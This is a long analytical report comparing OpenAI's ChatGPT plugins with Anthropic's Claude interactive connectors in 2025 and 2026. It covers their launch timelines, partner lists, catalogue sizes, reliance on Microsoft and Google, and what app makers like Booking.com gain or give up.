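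Developers did not have to do much either. According to Alpic, OpenAI moved existing apps into the new directory without requiring resubmission, and each app's MCP server stayed the same, with a plugin wrapped around it. Alpic recommended adding a skill, which requires no code changes. The move was much less disruptive than the end of the first plugins in 2024.

OpenAI also sought plugins from elsewhere. By August, the index of OpenAI's *Plugins* included a guide to converting a connector, or a plugin for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and submitting it to OpenAI.

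In Alpic's tests just after the release, only paid accounts had the new plugins. By late November, the directory was available on every plan, although individual plugins could still require a particular plan, region or device.

### Plugin extensions

Until September 2026, an app's interface in ChatGPT was normally part of a message that answered a request. Even the fullscreen view started from such a message. An employee who wanted yesterday's sales chart had to find the old conversation or ask for the chart again.

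Plugin extensions, which OpenAI announced at its DevDay conference on 29 September, let users open a tool without asking ChatGPT first. If the analytics company has built an extension, the employee can click its icon in ChatGPT's sidebar, look through her charts in full screen as she would in a separate program, and then ask ChatGPT about one of them.

Extensions can also add:

- *Working panels*, which stay open beside the conversation. The user can select information in a panel for ChatGPT to use, which could help because the model may otherwise have no record of a click.
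- *File viewers and editors* for the types of file that a product supports. A company that makes design software, for example, could let people open its drawings in ChatGPT.
- *Mentions*, which let the user refer to a specific item from the service when writing a request.
- *Forms and settings*, with which a plugin can collect the details it needs for a task.

#### Automations started by events

That day, OpenAI also announced a plugin feature that lets a change in a connected service start a task in ChatGPT, even when the user is away. *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a user who asks ChatGPT to watch a project board. When a colleague adds a task, ChatGPT reads the linked documents and drafts a plan.

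Plus and Pro subscribers had had a narrower version since 25 August, which could start tasks in response to new Gmail messages, messages in a Slack channel or changes to proposed code on GitHub. Tasks paused for the user to review any action that needed approval. OpenAI had to add support for each of those events itself, whereas the September system lets plugin developers add their own, using a proposed addition to MCP for events. Developers who adopted the addition while it was still a proposal might have to change their code later.

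#### What had shipped

OpenAI's release notes for 29 September say plugins "can now include" panels, sidebar views and file viewers, and that event automations work in supported plugins. DoNews, however, reported that OpenAI was still adding support for events. In late November, the help page said both features were available in some plugins and that more would support events as developers added them. So OpenAI had delivered its side of the system by then, but it did not say how many services had built anything with it.

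App suggestions took longer to arrive. Сизов (2026), in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, wrote after DevDay that ChatGPT would begin to suggest apps during conversations, an ability OpenAI had already announced a year earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI had said that ChatGPT could recommend and install plugins in some conversations, but Alpic had not seen this happen in its tests. The November help page mentions suggestions as an ordinary way to find plugins, but gives no figures on how often ChatGPT makes them or how often people accept them.

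#### OpenAI's reasons and the reaction

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "shared surface" where people and agents can work together and where developers can launch products directly to 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI made the same argument about reach in 2025, with a smaller number. The new figure is for OpenAI's "collective" users, so it may cover more than ChatGPT and can't reliably be used to calculate growth since the first launch. It also doesn't show how many people use plugins.

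Сизов saw the announcements, taken together, as an attack on the traditional app store, because people and agents would be able to find, run and use software without leaving ChatGPT. In *Vibe Check*, a review for Every based partly on several days of testing, Shipper (2026) concluded that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to become an "operating system for work". He liked the ambition but worried that more than 20 launches at once could make the product lose the simplicity that had made Codex good.

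Both descriptions are about what OpenAI is trying to build. An app store also needs people to find software and return to it, and OpenAI was still adjusting how ChatGPT handled this. In August it had changed its plugin rankings on web and mobile to favour plugins that people keep using after installing them.

### Changes since October 2026

The most relevant change since DevDay is Intelligent UI, which OpenAI began to release on 7 October. It lets ChatGPT generate interactive elements, such as calculators, bill splitters and small games, when they seem to suit the question, without involving an outside company. OpenAI's rules require a plugin to offer something that ChatGPT cannot already do, so a plugin that only splits restaurant bills is now harder to justify.

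ChatGPT had already started to show some outside services in its own format. Since August, users who ask for a restaurant table have been able to see free times from OpenTable, Resy or Yelp in the reply and select one to book. OpenAI's developer documentation specifies how to connect reservation plugins to ChatGPT's "Reserve flow". The outside company apparently supplies the times and the booking, while OpenAI decides how they look. In October 2025, by contrast, companies could design the interface themselves.

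Plugins also replaced custom GPTs for more tasks. When affected Enterprise workspaces lost the option to create GPTs in October, OpenAI directed people to Plugin Creator, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). A builder can move a GPT's published instructions and reference material into a plugin, and the original GPT then becomes read-only. People can still use and edit GPTs that haven't been moved until their retirement date.

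On 27 October, OpenAI added plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar on all plans, for the web, the desktop app and iPhones. By late November, some plugins in the directory had an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which means OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI warns companies that the badge does not replace their own privacy and security checks.

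## What did Anthropic launch in Claude, and how close is the parallel?

On 26 January 2026, Anthropic launched interfaces for nine workplace services inside Claude's conversations, 16 weeks after OpenAI launched apps in ChatGPT. Claude has since begun to suggest services during a conversation and to open partners' full editors beside the chat. Claude's apps closely resemble ChatGPT's in their technology and, since November, in where they appear. But the two companies started with different customers, and they still handle payments differently.

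### The launch of January 2026

Claude could already read from connected services and act in them, but it described the results in text, so users had to open the service to check them. Anthropic said the new interfaces, which varied by tool, would let people see what was happening and work on it together with Claude.

In Slack, users could check a formatted preview of a message before posting it. If a user asked Claude to tell the design team that a deadline had moved, the team would see the message only after the user had posted it.

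Amplitude's interface let users explore data in a chart that Claude builds from the company's analytics. Users adjust the settings in the chart itself, perhaps to look at a different month, instead of describing each change to Claude.

In Figma, Claude turned text or images into new flow charts or Gantt charts, which show a project's tasks as bars along a calendar. The announcement covered only diagrams in FigJam, Figma's whiteboard tool, so designers still needed Figma itself for detailed design.

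To use any of these, people opened Claude's directory, connected a service marked "interactive" and asked Claude for something the service could do. Claude then showed the interface without a special command.

### The edited launch post

Anthropic later rewrote its announcement in a way that could easily lead a reader to conclude that free users had interactive connectors from the first day. A copy from June 2026 still has the date 26 January and begins "Starting today", but it lists the Free plan, the mobile apps and Cowork, Anthropic's workspace for longer tasks, among the places where the connectors work.

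According to its launch-day text, Anthropic offered apps in Claude only on the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans, on the web and in the desktop app, and listed Cowork as "coming soon". The Decoder and the technology site Thurrott, in *Anthropic Brings Apps to Claude*, reported the same limits.

Free users therefore got the interfaces between 26 January and June. On 23 April, Anthropic said connectors were available on all plans, with mobile in beta, but it did not say whether that included the interactive ones. OpenAI, by contrast, had included free users from its first day, although not in Europe.

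### Claude begins to suggest connectors

At the January launch, people had to know that a service had a connector before they could use it. On 23 April 2026, Claude began to suggest services that fit the conversation. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a weekend hike and Claude brings in AllTrails, a trail guide, which shows routes nearby. The user can then ask for a shorter route or one suitable for a dog. If Claude suggests a service that the user hasn't connected, they can add it with a click, or a few taps on a phone.

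The same release added everyday services to the directory. Suggestions are probably more useful for these than for workplace tools, because an employee whose company uses Asana already knows about it but may never think to look for a hiking app in Claude.

When several connected services could help, Claude shows them all and lets the user choose. Anthropic says it accepts no paid placements and Claude ranks the options by how useful they are to the user. It did not explain how Claude judges usefulness. A service at the top of the list probably has an advantage, even without paid placements.

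Claude can suggest any connector in Anthropic's directory, and each one is eligible automatically, according to developer documentation from May 2026. Claude never suggests custom connectors, which users add by entering the address of an MCP server that Anthropic has not reviewed. A small company can therefore serve its existing customers in Claude without Anthropic's approval, but it must be listed in the directory for Claude to suggest it to new ones.

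OpenAI announced suggestions half a year earlier, but Anthropic released its own the day it announced them. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on how often Claude makes suggestions or people accept them.

### Whole applications inside Claude

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic let partners embed their existing applications in Claude. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) explains the purpose by comparing it with Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Programmers now describe what they want and review what Claude builds, and Anthropic wants other teams to work this way too. But those teams' material is spread across emails, apps and drives instead of being in one codebase like a programmer's.

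#### How a full editor differs from a card

Claude has inline cards like ChatGPT's. Anthropic's design guidelines limit a card to two buttons and four or five pieces of information. A card should have no menus, no scrolling area of its own and no second page.

A marketing manager might ask Claude about her team's launch plan in Notion, a service for shared documents. A card could show her the plan's title, owner and status, with a button to mark it as approved. To rewrite the plan's second paragraph, she would need a larger view. Partners could already build full-screen views, but each required a special page that normally had fewer functions than the partner's own website.

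Since November, users have been able to open Notion's full editor in Claude. The German news site KIberblick summarised Anthropic's announcement two days after the release. *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Notion and Confluence, Atlassian's document service, open with users signed in to their own accounts, and not as reduced previews. Users can rewrite a paragraph themselves or ask Claude to, and Claude's changes appear in the document as it makes them.

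The editor can fill the screen or open in a side panel, which at first takes up about half the width of the chat area. Either way, the manager can keep typing requests to Claude.

#### How it works, and what the partner decides

The partner's MCP server supplies a page, as it does for a card, but this page contains a second frame that loads the partner's own website. For the site to appear, the partner has to list its address in the page's security policy, and Anthropic has to allow that address for the connector.

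The partner chooses which views to offer and what Claude can do in them. According to Anthropic's help page *Use interactive connectors in Claude*, Claude "can only take actions the connector's developer has made available". If the partner gave Claude no function for deleting pages, the manager could still delete one by hand, but Claude could not do it for her in the same document. Claude's changes need the same approval as any other connector action.

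Some of these functions can come from the page on screen. Anthropic calls them app tools, and Claude can use them to change what the app shows, such as which rows of a table are selected. If a user asked to see only Europe, Claude could then update the sales chart already on screen.

People can also open a supported service without asking Claude for it, from the Artifacts page, where they find documents and other things they have made with Claude. They can pin the service to the sidebar. Claude saves pins separately in each browser, so a pin made on the web does not appear in the desktop app.

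#### Who has it

Cornelißen lists the new features as available on every plan, including the free one, but Anthropic is still rolling them out. They are in public preview and require the new version of Claude that combines ordinary chat with Cowork. In early December, Anthropic warned developers that some organisations lacked the side panel, app tools or the option to open an app without asking, even with the new version.

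The phone apps show cards and can fill the display with an app built for full screen. They don't yet have the side panel, partners' full sites or pins.

### Skills from a service's own server

On 24 November 2026, Anthropic let MCP servers supply skills as well as tools. For example, a shop owner on Shopify might ask Claude to redesign her online store. The server's tools may let Claude change a page or a product description. A skill from Shopify can add guidance that the tools don't include, on which changes to make first and what a good shop page needs.

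Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes how the server publishes its skills alongside its tools. Claude loads a skill only when a task needs it, which leaves more of the model's context for the task. The company can adapt a skill to one customer's account and update the instructions when it changes its tools. Users have nothing extra to install, and the company can change what it tells Claude to do without any action from them.

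OpenAI's plugins already combined skills with connections to services, as did some of Anthropic's, including those for Salesforce and Workday. But users have to install a plugin, whereas skills from an MCP server are available to anyone who has connected the service and has the feature switched on.

The feature is in public beta. Anthropic has turned it on for individual Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers. On Team plans, an administrator must enable it, and Enterprise customers don't have access yet.

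In the same release, Anthropic completed Tasks, which lets a server work on a long job in the background, and Elicitation, which lets the server ask the user for missing information along the way. Anthropic wants Claude to deal with a server "more like it works with another agent". If that happens, users won't see part of the work, and they will need an interface mainly to answer questions and view results.

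### How close is the parallel?

On launch day, Thurrott called the feature "similar to what OpenAI did last October with ChatGPT", and The Decoder wrote that "the strategy looks the same on both sides". The comparison was partly accurate in January 2026 and is more accurate now.

| | ChatGPT, October 2025 | Claude, January 2026 | ChatGPT, December 2026 | Claude, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
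| Standard for the interface | OpenAI's Apps SDK, built on MCP | MCP Apps | MCP Apps, plus optional OpenAI functions | MCP Apps |
| Audience | Consumers outside Europe | People at work | Consumers and workplaces | Consumers and workplaces |
| Plans | Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise | All, though some plugins need a particular plan | All, though some accounts lack the newest features |
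| How people call an app | By name in a message, or through a suggestion | By connecting it and making a request | By request, @ and its name, suggestion or, for some plugins, the sidebar | By request, suggestion or, for some connectors, the Artifacts page or a pin |
| Form of the interface | Card, carousel, full screen or picture-in-picture | Interactive view in the conversation | The earlier forms, plus panels, sidebar views and file viewers in some plugins | Card, carousel, side panel or full screen, including some partners' full sites |
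| Outside developers | Could build and test, but not publish | Could submit connectors to the directory | Can submit plugins for review | Can submit connectors and plugins for review, or share unreviewed custom connectors |

#### Where the likeness is exact

Both assistants now use MCP Apps for interfaces, and they adopted it within weeks of each other. According to Alpic, pages in ChatGPT could not at first use the standard to call tools.

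The sidebar features are almost as similar. OpenAI began letting people open plugins from ChatGPT's sidebar on 29 September 2026, and Anthropic offered the equivalent in Claude six weeks later. In its documentation, Anthropic advises developers who have already marked a sidebar app with OpenAI's `openai/ui` label to check what else Claude needs. It evidently expects some of the apps built for ChatGPT's sidebar to come to Claude too.

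#### Where it misleads

The Decoder wrote that both companies wanted to make their assistant the centre of "daily work", which describes Anthropic's launch well but not OpenAI's. Only two of OpenAI's first seven partners, Canva and Figma, were also among Anthropic's nine. The other five offered travel, homes, music and courses, and OpenAI's workplace customers did not get apps until November 2025. Anthropic started with workplace tools in January and added hiking and restaurant services in April. The strategies came to look alike because each company moved into the market where the other had started.

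Thurrott's article gets the order of the two launches right, but it describes MCP Apps as something Anthropic introduced, even though OpenAI helped design it. The idea is older than either launch. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker says MCP-UI began at the end of May 2025, more than four months before OpenAI's release.

The platforms differ more clearly on payments. OpenAI is testing its payment sheet, but Anthropic does not support purchases through a connector's in-chat views, even though its design guidelines recommend such views for booking and ordering. Claude itself may buy something through a connector after checking with the user. Anthropic's rule mentions only in-chat views, so it is unclear whether a customer could pay on a partner's full website inside Claude.

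The companies also treat partners' designs differently. Both assistants can generate their own charts and simple controls, but Anthropic says Claude will use a connected service's interface when it can handle the request, and will create its own visuals only for what that interface doesn't cover. ChatGPT has begun to show restaurant bookings in a format that OpenAI controls. That is only one category, and Anthropic could change its approach, but for now Anthropic offers partners a firmer promise that users will see the interface they built.

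#### How open each system is

OpenAI launched with chosen partners and opened submissions in December 2025. Anthropic added interfaces to a directory that was already open to other companies. The speaker at AI Engineer says both stores opened towards the end of 2025, so outside developers gained access to the two assistants at about the same time.

Both companies review what they list. OpenAI expects every developer to read and follow the policies in its *Apps SDK* documentation. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* labels connectors Verified, Community, or Custom, and only the first two kinds are in the directory.

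Among connectors in the directory, only those with a Verified listing can embed their own website or let people open them directly, without asking Claude to do it. A developer might build both features and see them work in a test, but Anthropic withholds them from anyone who installs the connector from a Community listing. Any company can use the MCP Apps format, but Anthropic decides which companies can put a full application in Claude.

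#### Who moved first

| Feature | ChatGPT | Claude | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services' own interfaces in the chat | 6 October 2025 | 26 January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Interfaces for free users | 6 October 2025, outside Europe | Between 26 January and June 2026 | OpenAI |
| Interfaces for workplace plans | 13 November 2025, as a preview | 26 January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Support for MCP Apps | Late January or February 2026 | 26 January 2026 | Anthropic |
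| Suggestions during a conversation | Announced 6 October 2025, still experimental in December | 23 April 2026 | OpenAI to announce; unclear for general release |
| Plugins | 26 March 2026 in Codex, 9 July in ChatGPT | By May 2026 | Unclear |
| Opening a service without a request | 29 September 2026 | 10 November 2026 | OpenAI |

OpenAI usually launched visible features first, while Anthropic led in the underlying connections, from MCP itself to skills supplied by servers. Because those skills are part of an MCP extension, other assistants could adopt them too.

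## Which companies put their services in each assistant?

Only Canva and Figma were launch partners for apps in both ChatGPT and Claude, but many more companies now offer apps in both. By December 2026, for example, Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customers, offered connections to both assistants.

### The two launch lists

Anthropic described what each of its nine launch partners could do in Claude. OpenAI gave examples for four of its seven partners. A dash in the table means the service was not on that company's launch list.

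| Service | In ChatGPT, October 2025 | In Claude, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | – | Build analytics charts and adjust them |
| Asana | – | Turn a conversation into projects, tasks and timelines |
| Booking.com | Travel booking; no example given | – |
| Box | – | Find files, preview them and ask questions about them |
| Canva | Turn an outline into a slide deck | Outline a presentation, then change its branding and design |
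| Clay | – | Research companies, find contacts and draft messages to them |
| Coursera | Watch a course and ask ChatGPT about it | – |
| Expedia | Travel booking; no example given | – |
| Figma | Design; no example given | Turn text and images into flow charts and other diagrams |
| Hex | – | Answer questions about data with charts, tables and citations |
| monday.com | – | Run projects, update boards and assign tasks |
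| Slack | – | Search conversations, then draft, format and review messages |
| Spotify | Make a playlist | – |
| Zillow | Browse homes on a map | – |

These lists make the two assistants look more different than they were, because they cover only the new interfaces. ChatGPT's older connectors could already search services such as Slack and Google Drive, as Notebookcheck explains. Claude's first connector directory, which opened in July 2025, already included Canva and Figma, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic’s Claude Now Connects to More Tools*. Claude could therefore work with Canva about three months before OpenAI launched Canva's app in ChatGPT, but Claude could not yet show Canva's interface.

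### How the lists converged

Anthropic made its move into consumer services in one release, on 23 April 2026. Anthropic named 15 services:

- *Travel and going out:* AllTrails, Booking.com, Resy, StubHub, TripAdvisor, Uber and Viator
- *Food and household jobs:* Instacart, Taskrabbit, Thumbtack and Uber Eats
- *Money:* Intuit Credit Karma and Intuit TurboTax
- *Listening:* Audible and Spotify

Booking.com and Spotify were among OpenAI's first seven partners, so Claude now had connectors for at least four of them. Anthropic did not say which of the 15 new services had an interface in the chat.

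OpenAI added workplace tools more gradually. It updated its Google, Microsoft and other workplace apps in March 2026, and on 19 June it let ChatGPT do more in Slack than search. ChatGPT could now join a channel, set a reminder or upload a file, for example, though some actions may need a Slack administrator's approval, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI added beta plugins for Zendesk, a customer-service tool, and OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. A week later, it began letting users open Box and Dropbox files beside the conversation.

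The largest addition for a single profession came on 17 November, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Sales* announced a plugin for salespeople and more than 30 new and expanded plugins from partners. The connected services include Salesforce and its competitor HubSpot, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Links ChatGPT for Sales to More Than 20 Business Apps* (2026).

ChatGPT has kept its consumer services too. *5 Free ChatGPT Plugins You Need To Try Today* (2026), an October list from the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, recommends Canva, Coursera and Spotify from the original seven, along with the travel company MakeMyTrip and a tarot reader.

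#### Full applications in Claude

The partners that embedded their full applications in Claude in November 2026 were again mostly makers of workplace software. Cornelißen lists eight from Anthropic's announcement:

- Asana and monday.com, for managing projects
- Smartsheet, for planning work in tables
- Canva, for design
- Dropbox, for storing files
- Carta, for recording who owns shares in a company
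- Vercel and Webflow, for running and designing websites

Anthropic also gave examples from Adobe, Atlassian, Box, HubSpot and Notion. With Adobe's tools, a user can retouch a photo or black out parts of a PDF. Figma, Shopify and Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, were still building their versions.

These 13 companies include four of the nine January partners but none of the 15 consumer services from April. Claude's catalogue has broadened, but the partners with the most complete interfaces still serve people at work.

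Besides Canva, at least five of the 13 companies also put their services in ChatGPT: Adobe, Box, Dropbox, HubSpot and Notion. Adobe's Photoshop was in ChatGPT's directory when it opened in December 2025, almost 11 months before Anthropic announced that Adobe's applications could open in Claude.

### Which promised partners arrived?

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement showed the logos of the 11 partners promised for later that year, including AllTrails, OpenTable, Peloton, Target, TheFork and Uber. If OpenAI's help page was up to date in early December, at least nine of the 11 were still missing from ChatGPT.

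OpenTable was available by August 2026, when it began supplying open reservation times to ChatGPT. The arrival dates of the other five are less clear, but two of them, AllTrails and Uber, were in Claude by April.

#### Salesforce in Claude

Anthropic's January announcement listed only one future partner, Salesforce, as "coming soon", but the wait was much longer than that suggested. Slack, which Salesforce owns, worked in Claude from the start, but Agentforce 360, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, did not. On 2 February 2026, Salesforce (2026) said customers would soon be able to use Agentforce 360 to take actions in Salesforce from Claude.

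The companies next announced a partnership called Claudeforce on 26 August. Salesforce (2026) described the partnership's first product as a plugin with 37 skills for salespeople, such as preparing for a meeting or checking whether a deal is in trouble. Only selected pilot customers could use it. PPC Land's *Salesforce puts 37 prebuilt sales skills inside Claude for pilot customers* (2026) noted that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, still spoke of "launching" Claudeforce that day. The announcement gave no price and, in PPC Land's view, no evidence that the skills were better than generic instructions.

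The beta launched on 15 September, almost eight months after Anthropic's promise. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it is available on every paid plan, but only to organisations that Salesforce approves. It was still in beta on 10 November.

Slack's connector supplies its own message preview, whereas the Salesforce plugin has Claude generate a dashboard from the salesperson's accounts and current deals. Benioff summed this up as "the UI is the AI", where UI means user interface. A salesperson can use Salesforce's data and rules without seeing a screen that Salesforce designed.

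Claude's directory also includes a separate Salesforce connector. Anthropic's directory entry, *Salesforce*, marks it as a beta and describes a wider range of uses, including summarising customer-service cases and creating marketing campaigns.

#### Salesforce in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced a similar partnership, ChatGPTforce, on 2 December, 14 weeks after Claudeforce. Salesforce (2026) says employees can use the plugin to review deals, prepare for meetings or build a campaign in one conversation, and update records by voice. Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, can continue the work afterwards.

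The ChatGPT plugin covers sales, marketing, and managing prices and quotes, while all 37 skills in Claude's plugin are for sales. EconoTimes' *OpenAI and Salesforce Expand Partnership With ChatGPT Workflows* (2026) describes the new functions as a beta, so neither assistant has a finished version yet.

It is unclear which assistant connected to Salesforce first. OpenAI calls its December plugin "updated", and ChatGPT for Sales already connected to Salesforce in November, so an earlier version existed. Salesforce serves both assistants. Both plugins build on MCP servers that Salesforce runs, which makes it easier to supply several assistants at once.

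### Canva in each assistant

Canva is the best service for a direct comparison because Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar examples of what it could do at launch. A consultant might, for example, want to turn an outline for a client presentation into slides in her company's colours.

In OpenAI's example, a ChatGPT user asks Canva to turn an outline into a slide deck. Anthropic's example for Claude adds a second step, in which the user adjusts the deck's branding and design in the conversation before showing it to a client. This difference may reflect the two announcements more than what Canva had built, since OpenAI's design guidelines also allowed full-screen editing tools.

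Since November, the consultant has been able to keep her Canva design open beside the chat in Claude, move a picture herself and, if Canva supports that change, ask Claude to shorten a heading. ChatGPT has supported working panels since September, but each partner has to build its own. Canva's presence in ChatGPT's directory therefore does not guarantee that she can work on the design the same way there.

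Someone making a presentation may not need Canva. Since 16 September, Anthropic has let Claude users on every plan, including the free one, create and edit presentations with Claude Slides. OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT Slides to some paid accounts a month later. ChatGPT Slides lets users edit text, images and charts, work on a deck with colleagues, and export it to PowerPoint or Google Slides.

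Users may not need Canva for branding either. *Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Claude Design, Anthropic's own design tool, can import a company's design system (its approved set of visual components). The tool then checks its work against that system. Anthropic says more than a million people used it in its first week.

Canva is still the obvious choice for the consultant if her company already keeps its templates and past presentations there. But both assistants can now make a plain deck from scratch themselves, so they compete with their partner Canva for that work.

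Figma is harder to compare because OpenAI gave no example of its use in ChatGPT at launch. In Claude, the Figma connector initially handled diagrams. Anthropic's help page now describes it as a way to review and annotate designs, which is closer to Figma's main business. Figma's full application was still not available in Claude by mid-November.

### How large are the catalogues?

The published totals are far apart, but they count different things at different times:

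| Date | Assistant | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2026 | ChatGPT | More than 300 | App integrations |
| 23 April 2026 | Claude | More than 200 | Connectors in the directory |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude | More than 9,000 | Connectors and plugins, including community-built ones |

The first figure comes from Bloomberg, and the others come from Anthropic's announcements of April and November.

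The two spring figures are the closest to a fair comparison, but both may include services without an interface in the chat. Anthropic and OpenAI also each decide what to list, so a longer catalogue may only reflect looser rules.

The November figure is even harder to compare because it includes plugins, some of which contain only written instructions. It can also count one service more than once, as it does with Salesforce's connector and plugin. The figure is about 45 times Anthropic's April figure, but the number of connected services almost certainly did not grow that fast.

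A figure of 9,000 also says nothing about use, and the GPT Store failed to become a market with far more entries.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer total for ChatGPT. Its more recent figures are for additions, such as the 66 single-service plugins from June 2026 and the more than 30 partner plugins from November. Adding these to Bloomberg's 300 would count some services twice, because the November figure includes expanded plugins from existing partners.

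A count of services with their own interface would be more useful, but neither company publishes one. Anthropic's help page lists eight interactive connectors as examples, but it omits monday.com, which had an interface in January and was among the first full applications in November.

### Microsoft and Google as suppliers

Microsoft and Google sell their own assistants, Copilot and Gemini, which compete with ChatGPT and Claude. The two companies also own the email, calendar and document programs that many offices use every day. An assistant that could not reach those programs would be much less useful at work.

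Neither Microsoft nor Google was on a launch list or is among the 13 partners with full applications in Claude. Their services mostly work through functions that the assistant can call, without showing the companies' own screens. For example, an employee can ask Claude to move a meeting in her Outlook calendar, but Outlook does not open in the chat.

#### What the assistants can do there

Since 7 July, Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector has been able to send and organise email, manage calendar events, and create or update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. OpenAI added its write actions nearly four months earlier. Anthropic's connector can read Teams, Microsoft's messaging program, but cannot post there. Before employees can use the new functions, company administrators have to accept the wider permissions in Microsoft's account system and enable the functions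 in Claude.

Anthropic released a beta for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides on 6 October. People can work on their Google files from Claude or use Claude inside the files (Anthropic, *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides*, 2026). Claude can also join Google Meet video calls as a visible participant, take notes and answer questions. This feature is in beta for Team and Enterprise customers.

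OpenAI has also made Microsoft's and Google's services easier to use in ChatGPT. Since 28 August, users on the main paid plans have been able to connect several Google accounts and check their work and private calendars at once. In September, OpenAI began letting people open SharePoint files beside the conversation and ask ChatGPT to compare or summarise them.

#### The assistant inside Word and Excel

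For detailed editing, Claude and ChatGPT often run inside another company's software, instead of that company's app running inside the chat. They do this through add-ins, small programs installed in the other software. Someone working on a budget, for example, can open Excel and ask the assistant for help in a sidebar.

Anthropic extended the beta of its Excel add-in to all Max, Team and Enterprise users in November 2025 and added one for PowerPoint in February 2026. ChatGPT came to Word on all plans on 17 September, after Excel and PowerPoint. Users install it from Microsoft's marketplace.

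This fits Altman's reported remark about what companies really wanted from the first plugins. Microsoft keeps users in its own interface this way, even when they prefer a competitor's assistant to Copilot.

#### Why rivals supply each other

Microsoft and Google could make these connections harder to use, because the assistants depend on their permission systems and on access to their services. ChatGPT now depends more on that access. In October 2026, OpenAI retired the connectors that administrators used to synchronise company content in advance, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* (2026). Companies now use apps that search Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams when a user makes a request. If one of those services refuses access, ChatGPT no longer has a synchronised copy to search.

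PPC Land reports that in July 2026 France's competition authority put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the market for AI agents at more than 84%. The authority warned that limits on access to data, or on how well products work together, could lock customers in. Google competes in that market and also supplies data to the other two companies.

Microsoft and Google also have reasons to cooperate. Business customers may expect to use their own files with whichever assistant they choose. They also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and companies that buy it there can use it in the Excel and PowerPoint add-ins. The bank UBS estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will account for more than 48% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2027, according to PPC Land. If that is roughly right, Google would risk a dispute with two of its largest customers by cutting their assistants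 off from Gmail and Google Docs.

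## What do app makers gain, and why have many held back?

App makers gain access to people who already use ChatGPT or Claude and might never open the company's own website. But they risk losing direct contact with those customers, control of the payment, and much of the information they would have gathered about what people want. Six months after apps came to ChatGPT, the apps were bringing partners little traffic, and some partners had deliberately limited what their apps could do. OpenAI has since made apps easier to find, but most sellers still have to send customers to their own websites to pay.

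### What a hotel-booking company gives up

Booking.com had an app in ChatGPT from the day apps launched there and has had a connector in Claude since April 2026. Suppose a traveller needs a quiet hotel in Lisbon for a three-day conference. If she starts on Google, Booking.com may have to pay for an advertisement to bring her to its website. There it can choose the order of the hotels, offer her a discount for opening an account and suggest a rental car. It can also record which hotels she looked at, even if she doesn't book.

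If a traveller asks ChatGPT for a hotel, the model can send Booking.com a tool call with the city, dates and price limit. Booking.com gets a request from someone ready to travel, without buying an ad. But the traveller may remember only that ChatGPT found her hotel, and the next time she asks, her answer might come from Expedia.

Booking.com also learns less about the traveller. She may have told ChatGPT that she sleeps badly and that her employer is paying, but Booking.com receives only what the model puts in the tool call. OpenAI forbids plugin developers from requesting the whole conversation or trying to reconstruct it. A plugin can ask for a short note on what the user wants only if that clearly helps with the task. Anthropic tells Claude's users that a connected app does not see their other conversations. These limits protect the traveller's privacy, but they also make it harder for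 Booking.com to find out why she rejected the first three hotels.

Booking.com also benefits from taking the payment at its own checkout, where it can offer extras and collect the contact details it needs to reach her again. If she paid inside ChatGPT, OpenAI would control the checkout page and could charge Booking.com for using it.

Booking.com can keep payments on its own site by letting a traveler search in ChatGPT and then sending her there to book. Most apps worked this way in March 2026, according to Hospitality.today's *ChatGBT app store struggles to gain traction* (2026), a summary for the hotel trade. But she has to leave the conversation to book, so she may start on Booking.com next time.

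OpenAI's rules limit what a company can do to protect itself. It may not charge ChatGPT users extra or give them a worse version of a feature that exists on its own website. The rules allow temporary discounts elsewhere, so Booking.com could still give travellers a reason to book on its site. They also seem to allow a company to leave a feature out of its plugin altogether.

Claude offers some partners another way to stay in contact with the customer. Companies with a Verified listing can show their own websites inside Claude, with their own design and the user's account. OpenAI was more restrictive, at least in August. It advised developers against embedding outside web pages, put plugins that did so through an extra manual review, and often refused to approve them for wide distribution. Plugin extensions have since given partners more freedom in ChatGPT.

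A company can also choose not to offer a plugin. If Booking.com did this, another developer should not be able to publish a Booking.com plugin instead, because OpenAI says it cannot approve plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service. But ChatGPT could still offer Expedia to a traveller looking for a hotel.

Few app makers could refuse access and then negotiate on the terms Amazon did. According to The Decoder, Amazon had blocked AI apps such as ChatGPT from using its product data. It then announced a partnership with OpenAI and a large investment in the company. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the announcement to 27 February 2026.

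### How people find an app

The simplest way to reach an app is to ask for it by name. A ChatGPT user can type "Booking.com" or choose the app from the tools menu, and a Claude user who has connected the service can ask for a hotel. This suits well-known companies, but it mostly brings them people who already know them.

A directory should be more useful to lesser-known companies. In *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, app makers complained that ChatGPT's directory did little for them. They were discussing the old App Directory, so the thread probably dates from the first half of 2026.

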